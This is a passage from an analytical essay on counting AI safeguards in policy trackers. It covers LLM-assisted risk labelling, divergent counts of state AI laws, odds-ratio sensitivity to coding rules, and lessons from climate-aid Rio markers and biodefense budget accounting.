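The published .83 may not be AC1. Arnold and colleagues also report Guilford's g as 91.4 on average and 71.4 for the weakest tag, but those look like plain percentages of agreement, since 15 out of 21 is 71.4%. Guilford's g doubles the proportion of agreement and subtracts one, which turns these percentages into .83 and .43, exactly the figures the paper gives for AC1. If the paper mixed up its labels, the real AC1 would be somewhat higher, because AC1 gives higher values than Guilford's g when a tag is rare. Either way, plain agreement of about 91% across the tags is good for work that involves this much judgement.

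### Labelling by machine

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have used a language model to relabel AGORA's documents by the 24 risks in the expert survey. The new labels are more useful than AGORA's own tags for testing the producer pattern, because they separate weapons and uncontrolled AI from fraud and discrimination. They still don't measure severity, so a document about one scam and one about a billion-dollar fraud get the same label.

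For the pilot, CSET and MIT picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing models with human reviewers on six documents. The small sample is a bigger problem here than it was for AGORA's tags. Cyberattacks and weapons come up in about one in six of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, so a sample of six would contain about one example. Conflicts between AI agents come up in only nine of the 684.

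In April 2026, MIT and CSET replaced the pilot's five-point scale with a three-point one that they considered more reliable, and changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. A document now gets a 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, a 2 for a brief mention and a 3 for "good coverage", which usually means at least a paragraph of clear, specific measures. Unlike the top score on Franklin's scale, a 3 doesn't require enforcement, and a law can get one without being in force. Of the binding documents in the April update, 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals, so counting everything on the map as a government safeguard would include many defunct bills.

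#### The trouble with "governance failure"

The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate what a document covers when the text contains language about governance. Nearly every document in a policy archive contains such language.

The worst case is "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI. It ranked first in the pilot, but MIT later concluded that the model didn't interpret the term well enough, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative told readers not to rely on the result. A law that sets up an oversight board uses much of the same vocabulary, even though it isn't about governance failure.

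The rules that Hung and colleagues describe are meant to prevent this mistake. A document describing an oversight body counts as covering governance failure only if it explains how that body might fail. Even so, the model found governance failure in 267 of the 684 federal documents and gave it more top scores than any other risk. Federal documents may discuss weak oversight this often, but Hung and colleagues probably should have repeated MIT's warning when they listed governance among the best-covered risks.

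#### What the labels say about Washington

The other results are more useful. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026, and these risks bear most directly on the producer pattern:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
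| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 |

Privacy and fraud appear in the most documents, but weapons and dangerous capabilities each appear in more than discrimination does, so the federal government doesn't seem to specialise in present harms. This comparison is rough because one document can appear in several rows, and a minor bill counts as much as a major executive order.

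The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons, printing each next to the other's figures. This is probably a slip in the table, but if the model worked from the swapped definitions, the two rows should trade places, which would put weapons second.

Newer models may do better. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, several models matched or beat the level of agreement between people when sorting incidents by broad type of risk and by severity, and were just below it on narrower risks. Laws are longer than incident reports and rely more on definitions, so these results may not fully apply to them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, a systematic check of the labels on laws is still under way.

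### Six laws or 219

AGORA collects state laws only ad hoc, so anyone interested in them needs a different tracker. The several available differ widely in how many AI laws they count American states as having passed in 2025.

The highest count comes from Vanderbilt University's AI Law Lab, which gathers bills from state legislative records. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, Winters and Weiland (2025) describe the lab's database as including "everything" and report that, by mid-August, it listed 1,065 bills active in 2025, 219 of which had become law.

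MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counts 144 laws from 1,208 bills over the whole year in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. It defines AI broadly. According to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the count includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees, and money to attract AI investment.

New York University's Center on Technology Policy found 159 AI laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) lists another 37 on data centres separately. It gives no formal definition of an AI law, but its examples range from laws on chatbots and health insurance to safety rules for the most advanced models.

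Other organisations count far fewer. The Transparency Coalition (2025) had counted 73 AI laws by late October, from nearly 600 bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) covers 210 bills that could affect private companies, about 9% of which passed. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has the strictest count, with only bills that regulate private organisations and apply across many industries. Its July 2025 tracker listed 56 bills, six of which had passed.

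| Tracker | Bills | Laws | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, to August | 1,065 | 219 | Anything on AI in state records |
| NYU | Not given | 159 | AI laws, without data centres |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | AI in a broad sense, including self-driving cars |
| Transparency Coalition, to October | Nearly 600 | 73 | "AI-related" laws |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | About 19 | Laws that could affect private companies |
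| IAPP, to July | 56 | 6 | General rules for private organisations |

The dates explain only a small part of the differences. By July 2025, NYU had counted 121 laws and IAPP had counted six. Definitions explain most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but not why Vanderbilt found more laws from fewer bills by August than MultiState did all year. One possible reason is how trackers handle duplicates. New York legislators often introduce two copies of a bill to pass one law. MultiState counts these as two bills but one law, which makes its success rate slightly too low.

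Even the six may be too many for 2025. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) includes some laws from 2024 among its signed laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, so the July total may cover more than one year. The Future of Privacy Forum's count also depends on how it interprets "affect". Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 with implications for private developers and users of AI.

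#### What is in the 144

MultiState's breakdown is the most helpful for the producer pattern, because it sorts laws by what they do:

- 67 restrict deepfakes.
- 28 put specific duties on private developers or on companies that use AI.
- 27 contain no duties at all, such as a law that sets up a task force.
- 22 apply only to governments' own use of AI.

The four groups add up to 144, which suggests that each law gets a single label, so MultiState has to make some arbitrary choices. One Texas law requires websites that host sexual deepfakes to take them down within 72 hours of a reasonable request. Another requires tools that make sexual images to check users' ages. Both laws put duties on private companies, but MultiState's November list of such laws includes only the second.

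Only two of the 144 laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal with the safety of the most advanced models. That is a little over 1%, while 47% deal with deepfakes. State legislatures therefore fit the producer pattern for governments very well, and much better than the federal government does.

IAPP's *US state AI legislation* gives a very different impression of the same legislatures because it leaves out laws on deepfakes, health insurance, hiring and government use of AI. Most state safeguards against present harms are in those areas. SB 53 and the New York law remain, and they make up a substantial part of the short list of signed laws. The exclusions make sense because IAPP wants to tell companies which broad obligations are coming. But a researcher who used the list to measure states' priorities would greatly overestimate their concern about catastrophic risk.

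The tracker also treats voluntary measures the same as compulsory ones. Some bills protect a company from liability if it chooses to assess its AI systems for risk. These bills look the same on IAPP's chart as bills that require the assessment.

#### The fight over 1,000 bills

The choice of definition became a political issue in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills and that companies couldn't be expected to cope with so many different rules. The Senate rejected the moratorium.

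In *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, goes through the bills and estimates that about 40% weren't really about AI. Of the rest, about 90% put no specific requirements on developers, and some helped the industry. That leaves roughly 60 of the 1,000. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so mattered for developing the most advanced models. Since about 80% of state bills fail, perhaps eight of those 40 would become law.

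Adler's percentages are rough and depend on his own judgement of what is "really" about AI, but people on the other side of the debate reached a similar number. According to Winters and Weiland, Dean Ball, then a technology policy official in the Trump administration, said that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

Winters and Weiland, who oppose the moratorium, also argue that 1,000 bills isn't many, because state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills a year on all subjects. This argument is weaker, because the share of all bills that concern AI doesn't matter to a company. The number of AI bills is also a poor measure of the burden on companies, whichever side uses it, since one strict law in California can affect a company more than a hundred narrow ones elsewhere. Asking critics to name the laws that contradict each other, as Adler does, would be a much better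 test.

#### Core and adjacent bills

The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID) at the University of Denver, tries to deal with the definition problem by using two categories. A bill is "core" if AI is its main subject, and "adjacent" if AI comes up within another subject, such as healthcare or employment. Software sorts the bills by searching their titles and, where possible, their full text for about 128 word patterns. CAID checked the patterns against roughly 650 hand-labelled bills, then dropped 36 patterns that were too general, including "bias", "token" and "temperature".

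CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States* counts 657 core bills in 2025, a little over half of MultiState's total for all AI-related bills. The difference can be larger in a single state. According to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), Colorado has had 108 AI-related bills, mostly since 2021. Only 38 were core bills, and 13 of those became law.

CAID's split between core and adjacent bills doesn't quite do what CAID says it does, which is to separate laws that govern AI from laws that use AI to do something else. CAID gives a bill on algorithmic hiring as an example of an adjacent bill, although such a bill clearly governs AI. The same bill could become a core bill if its drafters used the phrase "automated decision system", which is a core term. The core bills in Colorado also include a proposal to use AI against wildfires, which hardly governs AI.

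A researcher who kept only the core bills would therefore lose some safeguards against present harms such as discrimination and medical errors, but would keep deepfake bills, because "deepfake" is a core term. The adjacent bills are worth including in any test of the producer pattern, but someone would have to read them first.

Colorado also has a law that should probably be subtracted from its total. CAID describes SB 25B-004, passed in August 2025, as a transparency law that also delayed Colorado's AI Act until June 2026. MultiState mentions only the delay. If MultiState's description is right, Colorado's count of AI laws rose because the state postponed a safeguard.

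### Which trackers could show the producer pattern

The producer pattern can mean two things. The first is that most of the safeguards governments make deal with present harms, while most of those developers make deal with catastrophe. A tracker of laws can test the part about governments. The second is that governments made most of the safeguards against present harms, and developers made most of those against catastrophe. Testing this requires a dataset that includes both governments and developers, because every entry in a tracker of laws comes from a government.

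| Tracker | Includes developers' safeguards? | Separates catastrophic risk from present harm? | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Not systematically | No | Very little without more labelling |
| MIT's map | Not systematically | Partly, by type of risk | How the US federal government divides its effort |
| MultiState | No | Partly, by topic | How states divide their effort |
| IAPP | No | Partly, by scope | Little, since it omits most present-harm laws |
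| CAID | No | Partly, by keyword | How states divide their effort, after more labelling |
| Franklin's matrix | Yes | Yes | Both versions, but with only 21 documents |

Incident databases record harms rather than safeguards, so they don't help here. Franklin's matrix is the only entry in the table that scores company and government documents side by side, though its sample leans towards frontier AI.

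Federal documents cover weapons and dangerous capabilities about as often as they cover many present harms, while state laws are overwhelmingly about present harms. States kept this focus in 2026. Babwah Brennen counts 14 new state laws on companion chatbots by 1 July, when Illinois was the only additional state about to adopt a full safety law for frontier models. Connecticut adopted one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers. A dataset that combined federal and state documents would show a mix between the two, and the mix would shift towards present harms as more states were added.

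AGORA could probably become a good test of both versions with two changes. The first, which it already plans, is to collect major corporate commitments as thoroughly as it collects federal laws. These should include usage policies and child-safety commitments as well as frontier safety frameworks. The second is to add a severity tag with a stated threshold, such as California's. Models already label the severity of incidents as well as people do, so tagging a few thousand documents shouldn't take long. Checking the tags properly would take longer, because the sample would need enough catastrophic-risk documents to show whether two coders agree about them.

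## The same safeguards counted under different rules

An invented ledger can show how much the labels alone affect a test of the producer pattern. Suppose a researcher lists 20 safeguards whose goals and producers nobody disputes:

| | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 2 |
| States | 2 | 8 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a safeguard's goal is associated with who made it. Developers made 8 catastrophic-risk safeguards and 2 present-harm ones, so their odds of addressing catastrophic risk are 8/2, or 4. The states' odds are 2/8, or 0.25. Dividing 4 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 16. A ratio of 1 would mean that developers and states divide their work between the two goals in the same way. A ratio below 1 would mean that the states' odds are higher than the developers'.

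The odds ratio suits policy data because it doesn't depend on how many documents the researcher collects from each side. With ten times as many state laws in the same proportions, the states would have 20 and 80, and the ratio would still be 16. But developers' share of the catastrophic-risk safeguards would fall from 80% (8 of 10) to 29% (8 of 28). A high odds ratio therefore supports the claim that developers and states specialise in different things, but it can't show that developers made most of the safeguards against catastrophe, because that share also depends on how complete each half of the list is.

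### Adding twelve dual-goal safeguards

Now suppose the researcher finds 12 more safeguards that could reasonably go in either column, 8 from developers and 4 from states. In the table, each pair of numbers gives catastrophic risk first and present harm second:

| What the coder does with the 12 | Developers | States | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | (8/2) ÷ (2/8) = 16 |
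| Counts them all as catastrophic risk | 16 and 2 | 6 and 8 | (16/2) ÷ (6/8) = 10.7 |
| Counts half of each one in each column | 12 and 6 | 4 and 10 | (12/6) ÷ (4/10) = 5 |
| Counts them all as present harm | 8 and 10 | 2 and 12 | (8/10) ÷ (2/12) = 4.8 |
| Counts each one fully in both columns | 16 and 10 | 6 and 12 | (16/10) ÷ (6/12) = 3.2 |
| Labels developers' items catastrophic and states' items present | 16 and 2 | 2 and 12 | (16/2) ÷ (2/12) = 48 |
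| Labels developers' items present and states' items catastrophic | 8 and 10 | 6 and 8 | (8/10) ÷ (6/8) = 1.07 |

The first five rules apply equally to both producers, and all of them produce a pattern, though the strongest result is five times the weakest. Counting each item in both columns gives the weakest result because it adds the same number to the numerator and denominator of each producer's odds, which pulls those odds towards 1.

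The last two rules set the limits. If every item gets one label, the ratio stays between 1.07 and 48 however the 12 are labelled. In this ledger, a coder who chose labels to weaken the pattern as much as possible could not reverse it, but could make it negligible in practice.

The figure of 48 comes from circular reasoning. The coder assumes that developers care about catastrophe, therefore labels their ambiguous safeguards as being about catastrophe, and then reports that developers mostly make safeguards against catastrophe. Of the 32 labels, 12 come from this assumption.

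Few coders would openly classify safeguards by who produced them, but copying producers' own descriptions can have much the same effect. In the fraud case, copying them puts Meta's measure under catastrophic risk and the Federal Trade Commission's rule under present harm, even if the coder never meant to sort by producer. The descriptions may be accurate, since a company and a consumer agency can have different reasons for fighting the same crime. But they aren't independent evidence of what the producers do, because the producers wrote them.

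A longer list would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty due to labelling. If the original 20 safeguards were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) would run from about 1.8 to 143. With 200 safeguards in the same proportions, it would narrow to between 8 and 32. But if the number of dual-goal safeguards rose in proportion, the coder could still get a ratio anywhere from 1.07 to 48 by choosing how to label them.

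### When developers are missing

If an archive contained only laws, the developers' row would be 0 and 0, and the odds ratio would be undefined because it would require dividing zero by zero. The researcher could still report that states made four present-harm safeguards for every catastrophic-risk one, but developers might have made them in the same ratio.

If the researcher added only developers' frontier safety frameworks, the developers' row might be 8 and 0. The ratio would then be infinite only because the researcher left out the developers' usage policies and child-safety commitments.

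### Twelve real measures

Real measures are harder to label than the invented ones because coders can disagree about the producer as well as the goal. These twelve come from the six cases of fraud, abuse material, elections, red-teaming, provenance and incident reporting:

| Measure | Stated goal | Goal judged by what it does | Who designed it | Who required it | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
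| Meta's fraud outcome | Catastrophic | Present | Meta | Nobody | Meta |
| UK fraud evaluation | Present | Present | Government institute | Nobody | Government institute |
| Thorn commitments | Present | Present | Nonprofits and developers | Nobody | Developers |
| UK testing provision | Present | Present | UK government | Nobody; it only permits tests | Companies or charities, once authorised |
| Munich accord | Present | Present | Technology companies | Nobody | Technology companies |
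| Election-deepfake laws | Present | Present | US states | US states | Campaigns and platforms |
| White House commitments on red-teaming, 2023 | Both | Both | White House and developers | Nobody | Developers and outside testers |
| Government testing of OpenAI's o1 | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | US and UK institutes | Nobody | The institutes, with access from OpenAI |
| C2PA | Present | Present | Technology companies and the BBC | The EU, indirectly | Developers, camera makers and platforms |
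| EU Article 50 | Present | Present | EU | EU | Developers and publishers |
| SB 53 incident reporting | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | California | California | Developers |
| AI Incident Database | Both | Present | Civil society | Nobody | Volunteers and editors |

An odds ratio calculated from this list would be meaningless, because the measures were chosen for being hard to classify or instructive. A different set of twelve could produce almost any result.

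Judging measures by what they do changes only two of the labels, those of Meta's fraud outcome and the AI Incident Database.

Who produced each measure is much less certain. Only four measures have the same kind of party in every role: Meta's fraud outcome, the UK evaluation, the Munich accord and the AI Incident Database. The other eight involve at least two kinds. Election-deepfake laws are still easy to attribute, since most people would say the legislature produced them, whoever has to obey them. Attribution is harder when a law makes an existing industry practice compulsory, as Article 50 did for marked images, or only allows others to act, as the UK testing provision does.

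Developers have a role in at least nine of the twelve safeguards, mostly because they control the models. A government or charity may supply the authority or expertise, but it usually needs the developer to provide access, add a filter or file a report. A rule that credits whoever carries out a safeguard will therefore tend to credit developers, even for safeguards they resisted.

The measures overlap for different reasons, so they need different remedies. Classifying safeguards against fraud and political manipulation requires a threshold for when many small harms become a catastrophe. Tests and incident reports have no fixed subject, so labelling each test or reporting duty separately usually works. Neither remedy helps much with the White House commitments, which mention both kinds of risk in the same promise, so the fairest label for them is dual-goal.

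Some of the labels are open to challenge:

- **Meta's fraud outcome** is catastrophic only if the coder adds up the losses.
- **Government testing** would count as dual-goal if the item were all of NIST's testing, which includes public tests of everyday chatbots, instead of the o1 test alone.
- **C2PA and Article 50** could count as dual-goal if the coder treats manipulation at scale as a catastrophe.
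- **SB 53 reporting** could count as dual-goal by what it does, because a single death after a developer loses control of a model requires a report.

The labels for the Thorn commitments, the Munich accord and the election-deepfake laws seem much more reliable, because all three address identifiable harms that were already happening and none depends on a threshold.

### How aid donors label climate projects

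Governments that give foreign aid have faced a similar problem for almost thirty years. An irrigation system can reduce poverty and help farmers cope with drought, so a donor has to decide whether it counts as climate aid. The OECD's solution is a set of labels called Rio markers, named after the environmental treaties from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Separate markers cover adapting to climate change, reducing emissions (mitigation), protecting biodiversity and combating desertification.

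The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who report aid, gives each project a score on each marker:

- **2, principal:** the donor would not have funded the project without this objective.
- **1, significant:** the project has other main objectives, but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve this one too.
- **0, not targeted:** someone examined the project and found no significant aim of this kind.
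- **Blank:** nobody has assessed the project.

Officials have to score a project by the purpose stated in its documents, not by its side effects. For example, a project that prepares hospitals for diseases spread by climate change can count as adaptation only if its documents mention climate change. Promising to do no environmental harm or obeying local environmental law isn't enough to score above 0.

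The OECD lets a project have more than one principal objective if the donor justifies it. To avoid counting money twice, it adds the totals for adaptation and mitigation, then subtracts the funding for projects with both labels. The same method works for the invented ledger. If all 12 dual-goal items count as both catastrophic-risk and present-harm safeguards, each column has 22. Subtracting the 12 that appear twice gives the correct total of 32 but leaves the odds ratio at 3.2.

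The same database also has a quite different system, in which donors can divide a project among up to ten economic sectors, such as health or forestry, with shares that must add up to 100%. This resembles splitting each dual-goal safeguard in half. It works reasonably well for a budget, where someone can say that 30% of the money went on forests, but a promise to do red-teaming is harder to divide into percentages.

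#### What happened when outsiders checked

Donors choose their own scores, and they have often been generous. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012. They then scored each one again under the OECD's rules:

| | Donors' labels | Labels after the check |
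|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is the principal objective | 1,393 | 874 |
| Adaptation is a significant objective | 3,807 | 443 |
| Not explicitly about adaptation | 0 | 3,444 |
| Too little information | 0 | 439 |
| Money for adaptation | $10.1 billion | $2.35 billion |

About two-thirds of the projects did not explicitly target adaptation, including the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Eight of the ten most expensive projects also had scores that were too high.

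The "significant" label was far less reliable than the "principal" label. More than a third of the projects marked "principal" had a doubtful connection to adaptation, but only about one in nine of those marked "significant" had a credible one. This makes sense because it is fairly easy to check from a project's description whether climate change was the reason for it, while almost any farming or water project can plausibly be connected to climate change in some way.

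Weikmans and colleagues scored the projects only once, without a second coder, and relied mostly on short public descriptions. Some donors' officials may have known about climate aims that never reached the database. The results therefore show that donors did not document an adaptation aim for most of the projects, but not that those projects had no such aim. The labels were still wrong, because the rules require a documented aim.

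Earlier studies had found much the same. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) describe a study that sampled 115,000 aid projects and found climate-related content in only about 25% of those marked as climate-related. Their own search of 636,962 projects found very similar results. Both studies relied mainly on keywords, and the OECD objected that a project can concern climate change without using the expected words. Weikmans and colleagues read every description instead and still rejected most of the labels, so the keyword method can't be the main explanation for the mismatch.

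#### Mistakes and motives

The environmental group Germanwatch blames rushed coding, unclear definitions and political motives for errors in the adaptation labels. Confusion between similar categories seems to have been common. When Weikmans and colleagues sorted the projects differently, environmental projects with no adaptation component made up the largest group of mislabelled ones.

But not all the errors were innocent. Weikmans and colleagues cite later work by Michaelowa and Michaelowa, which found that over-labelling was related to political pressure on governments to act on climate change, such as pressure from strong green parties in parliament. Random mistakes would be no more common where the pressure was greater.

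Funding under the weaker label has also grown fastest. In 2009, rich countries set a goal of providing $100 billion a year in climate finance. Devex's *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects* reports that since then, funding for projects with climate change as their principal objective has tripled, while funding for projects where it was not the main motive has risen tenfold. The Center for Global Development (2020), a think tank, argues that much of the recent rise in aid marked for mitigation came from relabelling rather than new activities.

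AI developers and governments have reasons to prefer some labels, even without a $100 billion target to meet. A company under pressure to prove that it takes catastrophic risk seriously could describe its ordinary abuse filters as protection against catastrophic misuse. A legislature could add a line about biological weapons to a consumer bill. Both the filters and the bill would get full credit as catastrophic-risk safeguards under a coding rule that gives full credit for a "significant" aim.

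### Counting biodefense money

US biosecurity spending is a closer parallel, because it also covers both rare catastrophes and everyday harms. A hospital that prepares for an anthrax attack is also better prepared for a bad flu season. Researchers at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have tried for years to work out how much the federal government spends on such preparations.

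Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in the president's proposed budget for 2014. They included a programme if biodefense was its only goal or if at least one major element was specifically about biodefense:

| Type of programme | Example | Proposed for 2014 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense only | BioWatch, which gives early warning of biological agents | $835 million | 12% |
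| Biodefense and other goals | Grants that help hospitals prepare for many kinds of disaster | $5.86 billion | 88% |

A critic could put planned US biodefense spending at $835 million, while an official could put it at $6.69 billion, and both would be correct under their own counting rules. Sell and Watson avoid the argument by publishing both figures. Even the larger one leaves out disaster programmes that don't mention biodefense in their mission or description.

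The following year's count instead put each programme under its main focus, with a separate group for programmes that deal with several hazards or with preparedness in general. Under this rule, biodefense spending for 2014 came to about $1.7 billion. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because $6.69 billion was a request and $1.7 billion was an estimate of what Congress provided. But the new rule can explain most of the gap, which is too large to come mainly from a budget dispute.

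*Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimates that the government would spend $12.9 billion on health security in 2017. Over half would go to broad programmes, which the paper counts as a separate group. About 20% would go to radiological and nuclear threats, 13% to biosecurity, 10% to pandemic flu and new diseases, and 3% to chemical threats. A researcher who excluded the broad programmes to get a cleaner comparison would leave out most of the spending.

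The same could happen with AI. In the invented ledger, 12 of the 32 items (38%) are dual-goal, and leaving them out gives a ratio of 16. If most real safeguards were dual-goal, a ratio based only on the clear cases would be accurate for those cases but cover only a minority of what developers and governments do.

Watson and Watson note that nobody in the federal government officially tracks total health security spending. They recommend that agencies identify and classify their own programmes each year. That would be useful, because an agency knows its programmes better than outsiders do. But the record of the Rio markers suggests that someone else should check the labels, especially once money or reputation depends on them.

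### One main purpose or two labels

If coders must choose a single main purpose for each measure, the totals add up and a measure can't gain a second label just by mentioning another goal. The rule also encourages the sort of claim that was more reliable in the aid data. For most election-deepfake laws or weapons classifiers, the choice is easy and nothing is lost.

Classifying measures by their main purpose works badly when a measure doesn't have one. The White House commitments don't rank the risks they list, so a coder who must choose has to look outside the text. The most obvious clue is the producer, and relying on it moves the coder's result toward a ratio of 48.

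Giving a safeguard two labels avoids this, but makes it too easy to claim a minor goal. It also pulls the odds ratio towards 1, so the ledger's 3.2 is not evidence that the 20 clear safeguards follow the pattern less closely than before.

It seems best to score both goals, as the OECD does, but to keep dual-goal safeguards separate when calculating the result. The main odds ratio would come from safeguards with one clearly dominant goal. The researcher would publish it alongside the number of dual-goal safeguards each producer made and the ratios under the other rules, so that readers could see whether the result depends on the hard cases. A ratio that stays well above 1 under every rule is strong evidence for the pattern, but a range from 1.07 to 48 mostly shows that the coding rule needs improvement.

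### A procedure others could repeat

The following procedure combines the OECD's scores with the outside checking that the aid data lacked:

1. **Fix the scope before collecting anything.** Choose the dates, countries and developers. For each developer, collect usage policies, child-safety commitments and published technical safeguards as well as its frontier safety framework. For each government, include older laws that regulators have applied to AI, such as the law behind the robocall ruling.
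2. **Divide documents into single measures.** Count one duty, promise, tool or programme as one item. If twelve companies adopt the same measure, record twelve items but link them, so that others can also count them as one.
3. **Hide the producer.** Someone who won't do the scoring rewrites each item as a short, neutral description without names or legal language.
4. **Score the stated purpose.** Two people work separately and give each item 0, 1 or 2 for catastrophic risk and again for present harm. They copy out the words that justify each score. If there is too little information, they leave the score blank instead of entering 0.
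5. **Score what the measure does.** Two other people repeat the exercise using a description of the mechanism, without the stated purpose.
6. **Record the producer in four columns.** List the designer, the body that required the measure, the funder and the operator. Decide in advance which column the main result will use.
7. **Settle disagreements.** A third person decides, but the original scores stay in the published data. Measure agreement on the catastrophic-risk label separately, using a sample that contains plenty of likely examples.
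8. **Publish every result.** Give the odds ratio for both ways of reading the goal and for each producer column, with the dual-goal items treated in each of the ways shown above.

An item counts as a catastrophic-risk safeguard if it scores higher on catastrophic risk, and as a present-harm safeguard if it scores higher on present harm. If it scores 1 on both or 2 on both, it counts as dual-goal. Items that score 0 on both are excluded from the calculation, but the researcher should report how many there were.

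Step 4 needs a threshold for catastrophe. California's is a reasonable choice because it is already in law, with losses from separate events added up only if they share a cause. The coders should also record the size of harm each document mentions, so that anyone who prefers a different threshold can apply it without rereading the documents.

Hiding the producer from coders will work only partly, because some items reveal it. Only a developer would promise to "hold back a model", for example, and a fine clearly comes from a government. To measure the problem, the researcher can ask coders to guess the producer of each item after scoring it. If they nearly always guess correctly, the labels may still be partly circular, and the researcher should tell readers so.

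#### Trying it on four measures

Meta's fraud outcome would score 2 for catastrophic risk and 0 or 1 for present harm based on its stated purpose, so it would count as a catastrophic-risk safeguard. When scored separately on what it does, it would probably score higher for present harm than for catastrophic risk, and the published results would show this disagreement.

Article 50 would score 2 for present harm and at most 1 for catastrophic risk, since the reference to manipulation at scale comes from the code that accompanies it. It therefore counts as a present-harm safeguard whether or not the coder accepts manipulation as a possible catastrophe. A useful feature of the three-point scale is that the outcome doesn't depend on a debatable minor goal.

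The White House red-teaming promise would probably get 1 on each goal, or 2 on each if coders think the companies would have made it for either reason alone. Either way, it counts as dual-goal. SB 53's reporting duty would get 2 for catastrophic risk and 0 for present harm if coders score its stated purpose. Coders who score what it does might give it 1 for present harm, but catastrophic risk would still score higher.

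The OECD counts an objective as principal if the project would not have gone ahead without it. This test can be hard to apply to AI because nobody can observe what Meta would have done in a world without catastrophic fraud. Coders can instead check whether a document gives any other sufficient reason for the measure. Two people are more likely to agree on that than on a company's private motives.

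#### Using a model for the scoring

Thousands of documents would be too many for a small team to score by hand. Aid researchers have had the same problem. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022) uses machine learning to look for mislabelled adaptation projects, then tries to correct the estimated totals for the classifier's mistakes. According to the paper, fine-tuning a language model on very few examples tends to give unstable results.

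A simple version of such a correction shows why it matters. Suppose a model gives the catastrophic-risk label to 100 of 1,000 documents. People check a sample and find that the model catches 80% of the documents that deserve the label and wrongly labels 5% of the others. If x is the true number, then:

0.80x + 0.05(1,000 − x) = 100

Solving this gives x ≈ 67, so about a third of the original count was error. The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify which documents were counted wrongly, so people would still have to read any document that matters on its own.

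To test the producer pattern, the researcher should check and correct the labels for developers and governments separately. A model might apply the catastrophic-risk label too often to company frameworks, which frequently mention weapons, and too rarely to laws, which may define catastrophe in a different section from the duty. A single correction for all documents would leave that bias in place. Developers would look more concerned with catastrophe than they are, governments would look less concerned than they are, and the odds ratio would be too high.
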